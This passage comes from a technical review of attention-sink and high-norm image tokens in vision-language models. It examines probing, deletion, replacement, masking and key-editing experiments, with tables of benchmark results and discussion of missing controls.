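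*LatentLens* (2026) suggests one reason for the low success rate. An input embedding represents a word in isolation, whereas an image token may be more like a word in a phrase. *LatentLens* compares image tokens with the vectors that words acquire inside phrases. For one randomly chosen token, the nearest input embeddings were "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while the nearest words in context included "frizzy" in a phrase about a cat's tail. In the paper's random sample of tokens from ten VLMs, the words in context were consistently easier to interpret than the input embeddings.

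The nearest word is also an unreliable label for individual tokens. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 10,000 COCO images. Sorting tokens by their nearest vocabulary entry put a substantial share of the language-model sinks in the alive group. A cluster's average may be closest to "jav" even though many of its members are closer to other entries.

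### Nearly identical from image to image

Fan and colleagues' better evidence is that encoder sinks are similar across images. They averaged the encoder sinks' vectors within each of 1,000 random images and compared the averages. The cosine similarities were all above 0.99.

Kim and colleagues report the same similarity in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an average of 0.9994. *SinkPruner* (2026) also reports that high-norm tokens are extremely similar to one another, while low-norm tokens are diverse. Similarity within one image is consistent with both views, though, because several copies of one summary would also be alike.

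The claim that DINOv2's sinks are independent of the image rests on similar measurements. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) examined the giant version on 500 ImageNet images. The average sink vectors of different images were only 5.5 degrees apart. Sinks within one image were 3.1 degrees apart, compared with an average of 72.8 degrees for all the patch tokens within an image. The paper also predicted the sinks' direction from the encoder's weights alone. It treated each layer as a matrix, multiplied the matrices together and took the direction that the product stretches most. From layer 20 onwards, this was very close to the direction of the actual sinks.

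### How both findings can be true

As with DINOv2's registers, nearly identical vectors can still differ slightly, and a linear probe may be able to detect the difference. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement by any of these teams.

Suppose that each sink is the sum of a shared part *s*, which is the same for every image, and an image-specific part *u*. For images A and B, the vectors are $s + u_A$ and $s + u_B$. Let the shared part have length 100 and the specific parts length 10, with all three at right angles to one another. Then

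$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.990$$

For example, the sink from a photograph of a cat might be (100, 10, 0) and the sink from a photograph of a person (100, 0, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.990 because they share the large first entry. A probe that subtracts the third entry from the second still gets 10 for the cat and −10 for the person, so the probe's output distinguishes the two images.

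The shared part has a large effect on EmbedLens. The image-specific part is only about a tenth of the whole vector's length, so a word that matches it perfectly but has nothing in common with the shared part gets a cosine of about 0.1. If "igh" has a cosine of 0.2 with the shared part, it will be the nearest entry for both photographs. Getting "igh" both times would then reflect only the shared part.

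The results for DINOv2-giant show that near-identical sinks can hold detailed information about the image. Wang and colleagues measured an average sink norm of 434 in this encoder. If the formula above applies, an angle of 5.5 degrees leaves an image-specific part about 29 long, roughly half the norm of an ordinary token (57.6). Darcet and colleagues' probe could identify the aircraft model from the encoder's sinks in most images.

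The large shared part also has plausible sources. In OpenCLIP, the register neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified add fixed vectors to the sinks. *Tango* (2026) found another source in SigLIP, where some sinks occur at the same positions in every image. These sinks first stand out when the encoder adds its position embeddings, the fixed vectors that mark each place on the grid. Luo and colleagues could still name the object from SigLIP's sinks 85.0% of the time, although the sinks they used may not be exactly the same tokens as those in *Tango*.

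However, the image-specific part may be very faint in LLaVA. With Kim and colleagues' similarity of 0.9994, the formula gives an image-specific part of only 2.4 for a sink of length 100. The average of the alive tokens had a similarity of 0.8572 between images, which gives 38 for the same length. This comparison understates the difference, because averaging hundreds of varied tokens cancels much of what is specific to each one.

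A probe can compensate for a faint signal with large weights. The language model is less able to do this because it rescales every token to a standard length and then applies the same matrices to all tokens. The specific part of a sink therefore starts out much weaker than an alive token's. Luo and colleagues' word distributions suggest that the language model can still recover the main object from it, at least when no other image tokens are available.

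### An experiment that would settle it

The three teams also took their vectors from different places. Luo and colleagues probed the vision encoder, Choi and colleagues probed the layers of the language model, and Fan and colleagues searched for the nearest words to projected tokens. Their rules for selecting encoder sinks differed as well. The calculation shows that the findings can be compatible, but a direct test would need to use the same tokens throughout:

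1. Select the encoder sinks in several thousand images with a single rule, and record their vectors before and after the projector.
2. Average the sinks from half the images to estimate the shared part.
3. Subtract this average from the sinks in the other half.
4. Train and test probes on what remains, and decode it with EmbedLens and with the language model.
5. Decode the shared average by itself as a control.

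If the remainder is noise, the probes should perform at chance and the decoded words should be unrelated to the images. If it contains a summary, sinks from cat photographs should become more similar to one another than to sinks from photographs of people, and the shared average alone should still decode to "igh".

The subtraction matters more for the decoding than for the probes. A linear probe normally includes a constant term that can already cancel the shared part, so in principle its accuracy should hardly change. The probes are still needed because EmbedLens misses so much that meaningless words after the subtraction wouldn't prove the remainder is empty. Chance-level probe accuracy on projected sinks would be strong evidence that the sinks don't contain a summary.

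The average must cover sinks from many images, because subtracting the average of one image's sinks would remove any summary they might share. The centred cosine that Zhang and colleagues use instead subtracts an average taken within one image.

### Readable information and used information

Even if the probes succeeded on every sink, the language model might not use the information they detect. A probe finds the direction in the vector that best predicts a given property, but the language model may have no component that responds to that direction. Choi and colleagues make this point about their own results, and they then changed the attention that sinks receive.

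Zhang and colleagues' measurements show how a token could hold information without passing it on. In the VLMs with full attention and strong sinks, the sinks' value vectors are short and point in the same direction as the text sink's. At the layer where these sinks receive the most attention, they therefore contribute almost the same thing to other tokens as the text sink would, whatever else their hidden states contain. These models are newer than LLaVA-1.5, and the finding may not hold for LLaVA's encoder sinks.

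The location of a decoded word can also help show where the information came from. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) decodes image tokens at the layers of the language model and separates the tokens inside an object's bounding box from those outside it. If a sink on a patch of sky decoded to the name of an object elsewhere in the image, that information would have had to come from other tokens. Comparing such cases with the model's answers would show how often the model answers wrongly even though a sink holds the right information.

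Researchers can test whether a model uses the image-specific part by replacing it and keeping the shared part. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tested registers in small and base-size versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. After every layer, the experiments replaced the registers with zeros, their average over many images, random noise of matching size, or registers from other images. Zeros disrupted the attention patterns increasingly from layer to layer, while averages preserved them. These encoders' attention patterns therefore depend on the registers being present, but hardly on their image-specific content.

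That may not be true of larger encoders, since Lappe and Giese found that the class token in DINOv2-giant uses image-specific information from the registers. In a VLM, the equivalent experiment would replace the encoder sinks of one image with those of another. If the language model uses their content, some answers about a cat photograph should shift towards the beach when its sinks come from a beach scene.

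## Deleting or silencing the tokens

If a language model uses the information in a sink token, removing that token should make some of its answers worse. Researchers have tried this on trained VLMs in several ways, and the answers usually change very little. The strength of this evidence depends on what each experiment removes.

| Intervention | What happens to the sink | What can still read its content |
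|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It leaves the sequence | Nothing in the language model |
| Replacement | An average image vector takes its place | Nothing in the language model |
| Moving the outlier | An extra token in the encoder takes over its role and never reaches the language model | Later layers of the encoder |
| Masking | It stays, but text tokens can't attend to it | Image tokens that come after it |
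| Key edit | It stays and keeps its value vector, but attracts far less attention | Every token after it, though they attend to it less |

*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that a masked image token remains visible to other image tokens, so its information can still reach the text through them. Deleting the token also prevents this indirect flow.

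### Deleting sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B

Fan and colleagues deleted sinks from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model and ran 12 benchmarks in four groups. These test whether the model can answer varied questions about images (the general group), read text in photographs and documents, draw a box around whatever a phrase describes, and avoid reporting things that aren't in the image. The table also shows results for deleting dead tokens (the large cluster of near-identical ordinary tokens) or the same number of alive tokens.

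| Tokens deleted | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Encoder sinks | 58.7 | 37.2 | 54.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Language-model sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| Both kinds of sink | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens (about 30% of the image) | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
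| As many alive tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

(The paper's summary table has the two middle figures for locating objects, 54.4 and 53.8, the other way round. The order here follows the individual benchmark scores in its appendix.)

Deleting the encoder sinks changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on each benchmark by at most 0.6 points (with MME rescaled to a 100-point scale), and most of the changes were improvements. This is the most direct evidence that the model doesn't need these tokens for standard benchmarks.

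The comparison with alive tokens is limited by the difference in token counts. About 30% of the image is roughly 170 tokens, whereas an image typically has only three to five encoder sinks. The last row shows that losing 170 useful tokens affects benchmark scores, but not that losing four would.

The team also chose which tokens to delete by matching clusters to their nearest vocabulary entries, "igh" and "jav". Kim and colleagues found that this kind of matching can put language-model sinks in the alive group, so the deletion may have missed some of them. It is less likely to have missed encoder sinks, which form a much tighter cluster.

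When Fan and colleagues deleted the language-model sinks, the attention those sinks had received moved to text sinks in the system prompt. When they instead kept the language-model sinks in the sequence but weakened them by making them skip the second layer's feed-forward network, the average was again 52.8.

### Replacing sinks with an average token

Neo and colleagues replaced each selected token with an average image vector computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They did this for tokens with norms more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 3.1 per image in LLaVA-1.5, and separately for the tokens covering a particular object.

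The photographs came from COCO. In each, the object of interest covered about 2–4% of the image, and the model could identify it in the original but not after the team had covered it with noise. The team asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong.

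| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Object tokens (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object tokens and their neighbours (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |

Replacing high-norm tokens has a small effect, perhaps not distinguishable from zero. The paper describes a set of 4,318 images, but every percentage in the first two columns is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests that these results come from only 39 images. If so, the 5.1% is two images. The open questions were a separate set of 100, so the 3.3% is about three questions.

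In the last row, most of the sinks were still in place when the object's tokens were gone, but the model mostly couldn't name the object. This suggests that the sinks don't hold a summary detailed enough to identify a small object. They could still hold the gist of the scene, which these questions don't test.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) ran a similar experiment on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images. They replaced high-norm, random or object tokens with an average vector, then asked the model to list the objects in the image or give the coordinates of a box around one of them. Replacing random tokens provides a control that the deletion study lacks. The random row below uses about as many tokens as the high-norm row, 1% of the image's tokens in LLaVA and 4% in InternVL.

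| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | InternVL3.5-8B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| High-norm tokens | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| As many random tokens | 58.0 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Random 48% of the image | 54.8 | 25.7 | 81.7 | 59.0 |
| Object tokens | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, replacing the high-norm tokens lowered both scores by less than half a point.

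Replacing a few random tokens doesn't hurt performance either, and LLaVA-1.5-7B loses only 3.3 points on naming when the same average vector replaces almost half the image tokens. So the model can do without almost any handful of tokens, as long as they don't cover the object in question. The experiment is good evidence that high-norm tokens, unlike a text sink, are dispensable. But it doesn't show that they carry less information than other tokens, because ordinary background tokens can also be replaced without loss.

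The InternVL result may not concern encoder sinks. A cutoff of two standard deviations selects some tokens in nearly any distribution, even one with no separate group of outliers. Here it selected 4% of the image tokens, which suggests that many of them had only moderately high norms.

### Moving the outliers out of the image

Jiang and colleagues ran a different test with a test-time register, an extra encoder token to which they redirect the register neurons' activations. They added one to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which has a newer language model than LLaVA-1.5. The language model still received the full grid of patch tokens, but without the outliers or the register.

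| Benchmark | Original | With a test-time register | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 28.6 | 29.4 | +0.8 |
| MM-Vet | 33.4 | 33.9 | +0.5 |
| MathVista | 40.9 | 41.3 | +0.4 |
| MMStar | 46.3 | 46.4 | +0.1 |
| OCRBench | 41.6 | 41.3 | −0.3 |
| MMMU | 40.4 | 40.1 | −0.3 |
| MMBench | 68.5 | 68.0 | −0.5 |
| AI2D | 69.9 | 69.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 46.2 | 46.2 | 0.0 |

Four scores rose and four fell, none by more than 0.8 points. The benchmarks include school diagrams (AI2D), mathematics with figures (MathVista) and university-level exam questions (MMMU).

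With this intervention, the language model loses whatever the outliers held, but the patches that would have become outliers keep their own content. The loss and the gain could in principle cancel out, though the gain is probably tiny because outliers tend to form on featureless patches, which have little content to recover.

A more serious complication is that the register stays in the encoder's sequence until the end, so CLIP's later layers can copy its information into ordinary patch tokens, which do reach the language model. The result therefore shows that the language model doesn't need a separate token for the summary, but it may still need the information.

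Keeping the register in the encoder also avoids the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues saw when they silenced OpenCLIP's register neurons without providing a register. Deleting sinks at the language model's input avoids this loss as well, because the encoder has already finished using them and the language model may not need them.

### Blocking attention from the text

Kang and colleagues left the image tokens in place and prevented text tokens from attending to the sinks. Their experiment concerns language-model sinks, which they identified at each layer by a sink-dimension value of at least 20. Before the softmax, they added a mask to the attention scores:

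$$M_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{if } i \text{ is a text token and } j \text{ is an image sink at that layer}$$

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero and redistributes the freed attention among the remaining tokens. The team tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Masking the sinks had little effect on the POPE score, whereas masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially.

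The drop in the random condition is surprising, given how little removing random tokens affected the models Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at every layer. With seven tokens per layer and 32 layers, random masking would affect about 186 different tokens, each in only one or two layers. The sinks are mostly the same few tokens from layer 2 to the end. Both conditions therefore mask the same number of tokens per layer, but random masking affects more of the image. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency, and also warn that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

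They give a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on masking. The vector that image token *j* adds to text token *i* has length

$$\left\| \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\|$$

where $x_j$ is the image token's hidden state and $W_{OV}$ combines the matrix that computes values with the one that computes the head's output. On average, this length was much smaller for sinks than for image tokens in general, even though the sinks' attention weights were larger.

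*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* reports that, in the same VLM, hiding the image tokens that received the most attention from the text made answers considerably worse, while hiding those that received the least had little effect. The tokens with the most attention include both sinks and tokens on the relevant object. Kang and colleagues' result suggests that the harm came from losing the object tokens rather than the sinks.

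Masking by sink-dimension value also can't identify language-model sinks in the first layers, because their spikes don't appear until layer 2. Text tokens can still attend to them there. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that question tokens in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B collect general information about the image in roughly the first five layers. Fan and colleagues' method avoids this problem by deleting tokens before the first layer.

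### Editing the keys

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced a gentler intervention that changes only the part of a sink's key that attracts attention. Let $\hat{u}$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key. For each image token whose centred cosine with that key exceeds 0.5, the edit is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{m \in I}\, \langle k_m, \hat{u}\rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

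where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product and *I* is the set of image tokens. The dot product measures how far a key extends in the text sink's direction, and the edit sets this component to the median for the image. For example, if $\hat{u}$ is (1, 0), the median is 0.5 and a sink has the key (6, 2), the new key is (0.5, 2). The queries and values don't change. The team applied the edit in every layer, except where more than 2% of the image tokens met the condition, since so many matches suggest a property of the image as a whole.

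They measured the effect on multiple-choice questions from V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer before and after the edit, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. If a model was certain of that token before the edit and gave it a probability of 59% afterward, the divergence would be about 0.53.

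| VLM | Question's attention to the text sink | Accuracy | Same answer as before | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Not given | 68% → 65% | 85% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Not given | 44% → 44% | 96% | 0.031 |
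| Gemma-4-E2B | Not given | 39% → 36% | 78% | 0.132 |

The first four VLMs have strong image sinks and use full attention, so every token can attend to all earlier ones. The attention that their image sinks lose goes back to the text sink, and the attention on the object in question stays about the same. Accuracy changes by three points at most. The drop in InternVL3.5-8B is probably noise, since on two sets of high-resolution photographs from another benchmark, HR-Bench, its accuracy fell by one point on one set and rose by one point on the other.

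The edit also has little effect on longer answers. Zhang and colleagues tested InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B on 60 questions, with up to 192 tokens of reasoning per question and the edit active throughout. The divergence at each token stayed at a few thousandths and didn't grow as the answer went on.

Deleting or silencing the sinks changes little because their value vectors are short. At the layer where the sinks receive the most attention, subtracting their contribution barely changes the direction of the attention output (cosine of at least 0.98). Their value vectors also point in a similar direction to the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with −0.1 for a typical image token. The layer therefore receives nearly the same small vector when attention moves from an image sink to the text sink.

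The team also removed image tokens from Qwen3-VL-8B partway through its language model, keeping only the half or quarter that received the most attention. The model's answers were identical whether or not the kept tokens included the sinks. This is weak evidence about sinks in particular, because the model evidently no longer needed most of the other image tokens either.

A loss of accuracy after an edit doesn't prove that the sinks carried information. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, the edit lowered accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61%, and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues traced the drop to layer 2, where moving weakly aligned keys to the median had created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. When they left the first quarter of the layers alone, accuracy on V\* was 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

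### Gemma-4, where the sinks do affect the output

In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, the image sinks appear to take the place of the text sink, which lies outside the question tokens' attention window. These image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Their combined contribution is 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole attention output, which is possible because the other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting it greatly changes the output's direction. The cosine similarity between the original output and what remains is 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.02 in Gemma-4-E2B.

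The key edit therefore shifts the output probabilities much more than in the other VLMs, but accuracy still falls by no more than three points on V\*, the same as in InternVL3.5-8B. The size of the shift also varies between benchmarks. For Gemma-4-12B, the divergence was 0.531 on V\* but 0.002 and 0.085 on the two HR-Bench sets, and Zhang and colleagues haven't found out why.

The edit barely weakens the sinks in Gemma-4, so it isn't a clean test of removing them. In Gemma-4-E2B, the strongest image token's share of the attention to the image falls only from 41% to 39%. The measurements of value vectors are therefore better evidence that these layers depend on the sinks.

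A model can depend on a sink without using information about the image. Gemma-4's layers might need a fixed vector that is the same for every image. LLaMA2-7B, for example, needs its massive activations but works equally well when they are replaced with their averages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reads its image sinks, but they don't test whether what it reads differs between images. Replacing the sinks' values with an average over many images would test this.

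### Absent, unused or redundant

Deleting a token may leave the answers unchanged for at least three reasons. The token may hold no summary of the image, it may hold one that the language model never uses, or the language model may use the summary but be able to get the same information from other tokens. Deletion alone can't distinguish between these, but combining it with other tests could.

| Explanation | Probe for image content in the sinks | Deleting only the sinks | Deleting the sinks when few other image tokens remain |
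|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is absent | Chance level | No loss | No loss |
| The summary is unused | Above chance | No loss | No loss |
| The summary is redundant | Above chance | No loss | Loss |

The probes on LLaVA's encoder sinks scored above chance, which counts against the first explanation. Redundancy is plausible because LLaVA can infer the gist of a scene from more than 500 other image tokens, and because the gist is also stored outside them. *What's in the Image?* reports that VLMs store global information about the image in the tokens of the user's request, and can write surprisingly detailed descriptions from those tokens without direct access to the image.

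The last column is the most useful test, but a loss there can show only that a model is able to use the summary, not that it normally does. With most image tokens removed, a model may start to rely on sinks that it doesn't normally use, just as Salazar and colleagues' models switched to another route when the usual one was blocked. Luo and colleagues went further and gave the model only the sinks.

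The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of tokens. Probes on sinks did best for the main object, the brightness of the image and the number of objects, and worst for position. V\* and tasks that require a box around an object are therefore poor tests of whether sinks summarize the image, since V\* questions concern small details and boxes depend on position. POPE questions are about whether particular objects are present, which a model can answer from the object tokens alone. Questions about the type of scene, the lighting or the number of objects would be a more sensitive test.

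MME and MMBench, two of the benchmarks in Fan and colleagues' general group, contain some questions of this kind. MME, for example, tests counting and scene recognition separately. But the team reports only a total for each benchmark, which can hide a real effect. If one question in 20 depended on the summary and accuracy on those questions fell by ten points, the total would fall by only half a point, about as much as these scores vary anyway. A breakdown by question type would show whether that had happened.

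Running such tests on newer VLMs would also help. The deletion, replacement and test-time register results for encoder sinks all come from LLaVA-type models with CLIP encoders, apart from the doubtful case of InternVL3.5-8B. Kang and colleagues masked language-model sinks, and Zhang and colleagues chose tokens by their keys inside the language model, regardless of their norms in the encoder. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a VLM such as Qwen3-VL uses its encoder's high-norm tokens, if there are any.

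## Giving the model only the sinks, or changing their weight

Deleting the sinks leaves more than 500 other image tokens, which may hold the same information. Luo and colleagues did the opposite and gave the language model only the encoder sinks. They also compared different kinds of question, because a summary of the image should help with some more than others. Choi and colleagues kept all the tokens and changed how strongly the sinks attract attention, one layer at a time.

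### Sorting the questions

Luo and colleagues expected sinks to help with questions about the whole image and to get in the way of questions about a detail. They also expected a few tokens to summarise a simple image better than a crowded one. To test this, they sampled 600 image–question pairs evenly from five benchmarks: GQA, MME, MathVista, ScienceQA (school science) and TextVQA (reading text in photographs). GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated each pair from 0 to 5 on two scales:

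- Image complexity: a line drawing scores 0, a single apple on a plain table scores 1, and a busy street during a night festival scores 5.
- Globalness of the question: a question about one pixel scores 0, the colour of a shirt scores 2, and the mood of the whole photograph scores 5.

The team then sorted the image-question pairs into three groups. Pairs with a simple image are "global", pairs with a complex image and a question about a detail are "local", and all others are "mixed". LLaVA-7B and TinyLLaVA-0.5B answered each question twice, once using only the sinks and once using only the other image tokens. The models did well on the global group with the sinks, but on the local group they did better with the other tokens.

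The name "global" is misleading because the grouping depends only on the image. A question about the size of one angle in a geometry diagram counts as global because the diagram is a simple image. A question about whether a busy photograph shows a beer garden counts as mixed, even though it is about the gist. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether sinks are enough for simple images than of whether they help with gist questions.

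The ratings are also only moderately reliable. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o and human raters reached 0.53 for image complexity and 0.43 for globalness. Two people who rated the same 14 pairs reached 0.69 and 0.58.

### Scores from the sinks alone

The clearest figures come from a LLaVA-7B that Luo and colleagues retrained with one projector for the sinks and another for the remaining tokens. The last two columns compare a handful of sinks with more than 570 other tokens.

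| Test | Original model, full image | Two projectors, full image | Two projectors, sinks only | Two projectors, other tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, geometry | 20.92 | 23.43 | 28.87 | 21.76 |
| MathVista, algebra | 25.27 | 26.69 | 30.96 | 23.84 |
| MathVista, logic | 13.51 | 13.51 | 21.62 | 13.51 |
| MME, code reasoning | 42.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| MME, reading text | 125.0 | 130.0 | 130.0 | 132.5 |
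| MME, position | 133.33 | 136.67 | 63.33 | 141.67 |
| MMMU | 35.8 | 36.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 |
| ScienceQA | 68.91 | 69.61 | 65.29 | 68.86 |

Each image in MME has two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The maximum is 200, random guessing scores about 75, and always answering yes scores 50.

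The sinks' score of 63.33 on position is therefore below random guessing. This agrees with the linear-probe results, which showed almost no information about position in CLIP's sinks. On code reasoning, the sinks score 72.5, which is also no better than guessing. They beat the full image by 17.5 points because the full image does worse than chance.

The score for reading text is odd for a different reason. The sinks alone match the full image at 130, even though reading is a local task and a summary of the gist shouldn't include the exact spelling of a word. Either the sinks hold more detail than the probes suggest, or the model can answer many of these questions without reading the text. The test is also small, since the scores are consistent with a set of only 40 questions.

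The original LLaVA-7B, which has a single projector, is also weak on spatial questions. Luo and colleagues tested it on MME and on the spatial questions in BLINK, where guessing yes or no scores about 50%.

| Test | LLaVA-7B, full image | LLaVA-7B, sinks only | TinyLLaVA-0.5B, full image | TinyLLaVA-0.5B, sinks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, spatial relations | 67.13 | 51.05 | 53.85 | 53.85 |
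| MME, position | 133.33 | 55.00 | 101.66 | 63.33 |
| MME, counting | 160.00 | 60.00 | 101.66 | 98.33 |

The counting result is the most informative. Linear probes could count objects from CLIP's sinks well above chance, but LLaVA-7B counts no better than chance when given the same sinks. The sinks therefore contain information that a probe can read but the language model doesn't use, at least when the sinks are its only image tokens. TinyLLaVA-0.5B, which has a different encoder, counts almost as well from its sinks as from the full image, but poorly from both.

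### Do sinks interfere with local questions?

The claim that sinks interfere with local questions is based on comparing the full image with the same image without its sinks. In the two-projector LLaVA-7B, removing the sinks raises the MME position score from 136.67 to 141.67. MME has only about 60 position questions, so one more correct answer can account for the whole gain if the model already answered the other question about the same image correctly.

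Larger benchmarks show no interference. On GQA's 12,578 test questions, a 3-billion-parameter TinyLLaVA with two projectors scored 60.0% with the sinks and 60.02% without them. On TextVQA's 5,000 questions, it scored 47.7% with them and 47.51% without. Luo and colleagues compare the scores without sinks to those of a baseline with one projector, which scored 51.09% on GQA and 41.15% on TextVQA. The new projectors and the retraining produced that gap, not the removal of the sinks.

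The same TinyLLaVA scored 39.13% on GQA when given only the handful of sink tokens. Some GQA questions can be answered by guessing a common answer, and the team didn't run the model without an image, so it's unclear how much of the score came from guessing.

### How a few tokens can beat the full image on geometry

The geometry result is the best-known evidence that LLaVA's sinks are useful. The original LLaVA-7B also improved, from 20.92% with the full image to 30.13% with the sinks alone, so the result doesn't depend on the second projector. The percentages fit a set of 239 questions, which makes the gain 22 questions. On a related category, geometry problem solving, the score rose from 21.15% to 34.13%, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

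Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to the summary in the sinks, but a geometry problem usually depends on which label belongs to which angle or side, and a coarse summary would lose that information.

A second possibility is that the full image distracts the model. Luo and colleagues argue that the language model struggles to use sinks and other tokens together. The model may do worse with hundreds of tokens from a diagram it can't interpret than with almost none. This could explain why removing tokens helps, but it doesn't explain where the right answers come from.

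The model's correct answers could come from the text. One of the team's examples gives angle 1 as 50 degrees and asks for angle 2, and 50 and 130 are good guesses even without the diagram. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports how well simple guessing does on these questions.

| Method | Geometry | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| The most frequent answer every time | 31.4 | 24.3 |
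| Original LLaVA-7B, full image | 20.92 | 13.51 |
| Two-projector LLaVA-7B, sinks only | 28.87 | 21.62 |
| Original LLaVA-7B, sinks only | 30.13 | Not reported |

LLaVA-7B does about as well as random answers with the full image. Given only the sinks, it improves but still does slightly worse than a method that ignores both the image and the question. A change in how the model guesses could therefore account for the whole gain. For geometry problem solving, Lu and colleagues also tested three language models from 2023 on the question text alone. ChatGPT scored 26.9%, Claude 2 34.1% and GPT-4 37.0%, so a model given no diagram can do as well as LLaVA did with only the sinks (34.13%).

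Two controls are missing, one that runs the same LLaVA with no image and one that gives it sinks from another image. The geometry score should fall in both cases if the sinks supply a summary of the image, but stay near 30% if the answers come from the text. A third control that replaces the sinks with a few ordinary tokens would show whether any small set of image tokens has the same effect.

The closest existing comparison is in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which ran LLaVA-1.5-7B without images. The model scored 64.1% on ScienceQA without images and 68.7% with them. On MMMU, it scored 29.9% without images and 34.4% with them. Luo and colleagues' sinks-only scores are 1.2 points above the no-image score on ScienceQA (65.29%) and 3.5 points above it on MMMU (33.4%). The models and scoring code differ, so these gaps are only a rough guide,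 but they suggest that the sinks can add little on ScienceQA and somewhat more on MMMU.

The same LLaVA model scored 20.3% on MathVista as a whole without images and 23.6% with them. Removing the image therefore doesn't improve mathematical answers in general, which counts somewhat against the guessing explanation. But geometry makes up only about a quarter of the questions, so losses on charts and tables could hide a gain there.

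This control matters more for newer models, because they can answer more questions from text alone. *MMGist* (2026) tested five recent models without images and found an accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D.

### Scaling the keys

Choi and colleagues' method avoids the extreme step of withholding the image. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time, they multiplied the key of each image token by a coefficient before computing attention:

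$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_j\, q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(s_m\, q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $s_j$ is $\rho$ for encoder sinks and $1-\rho$ for all other image tokens. Text tokens keep a coefficient of 1. The team tried 11 values of $\rho$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in each of the 32 layers, which makes 352 versions of the model.

A low $\rho$ is meant to weaken the sinks and a high $\rho$ to strengthen them. But multiplying a key by zero sets its attention score to zero, which raises the score if it was negative. Sun and colleagues found that many scores in LLaMA2-7B are negative.

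For example, suppose the text sink has a score of 2, one encoder sink has −4, and 575 ordinary image tokens have −6 each. The encoder sink then receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token, which matches the average Luo and colleagues measured.

| Setting | Score of the encoder sink | Score of each ordinary token | Attention to the text sink | Attention to the encoder sink | Attention to all ordinary tokens |
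|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −4 | −6 | 83.7% | 0.2% | 16.1% |
| Encoder sink removed | −∞ | −6 | 83.8% | 0% | 16.2% |
| ρ = 0 | 0 | −6 | 75.3% | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| ρ = 0.5 | −2 | −3 | 20.4% | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| ρ = 1 | −4 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.003% | 98.7% |

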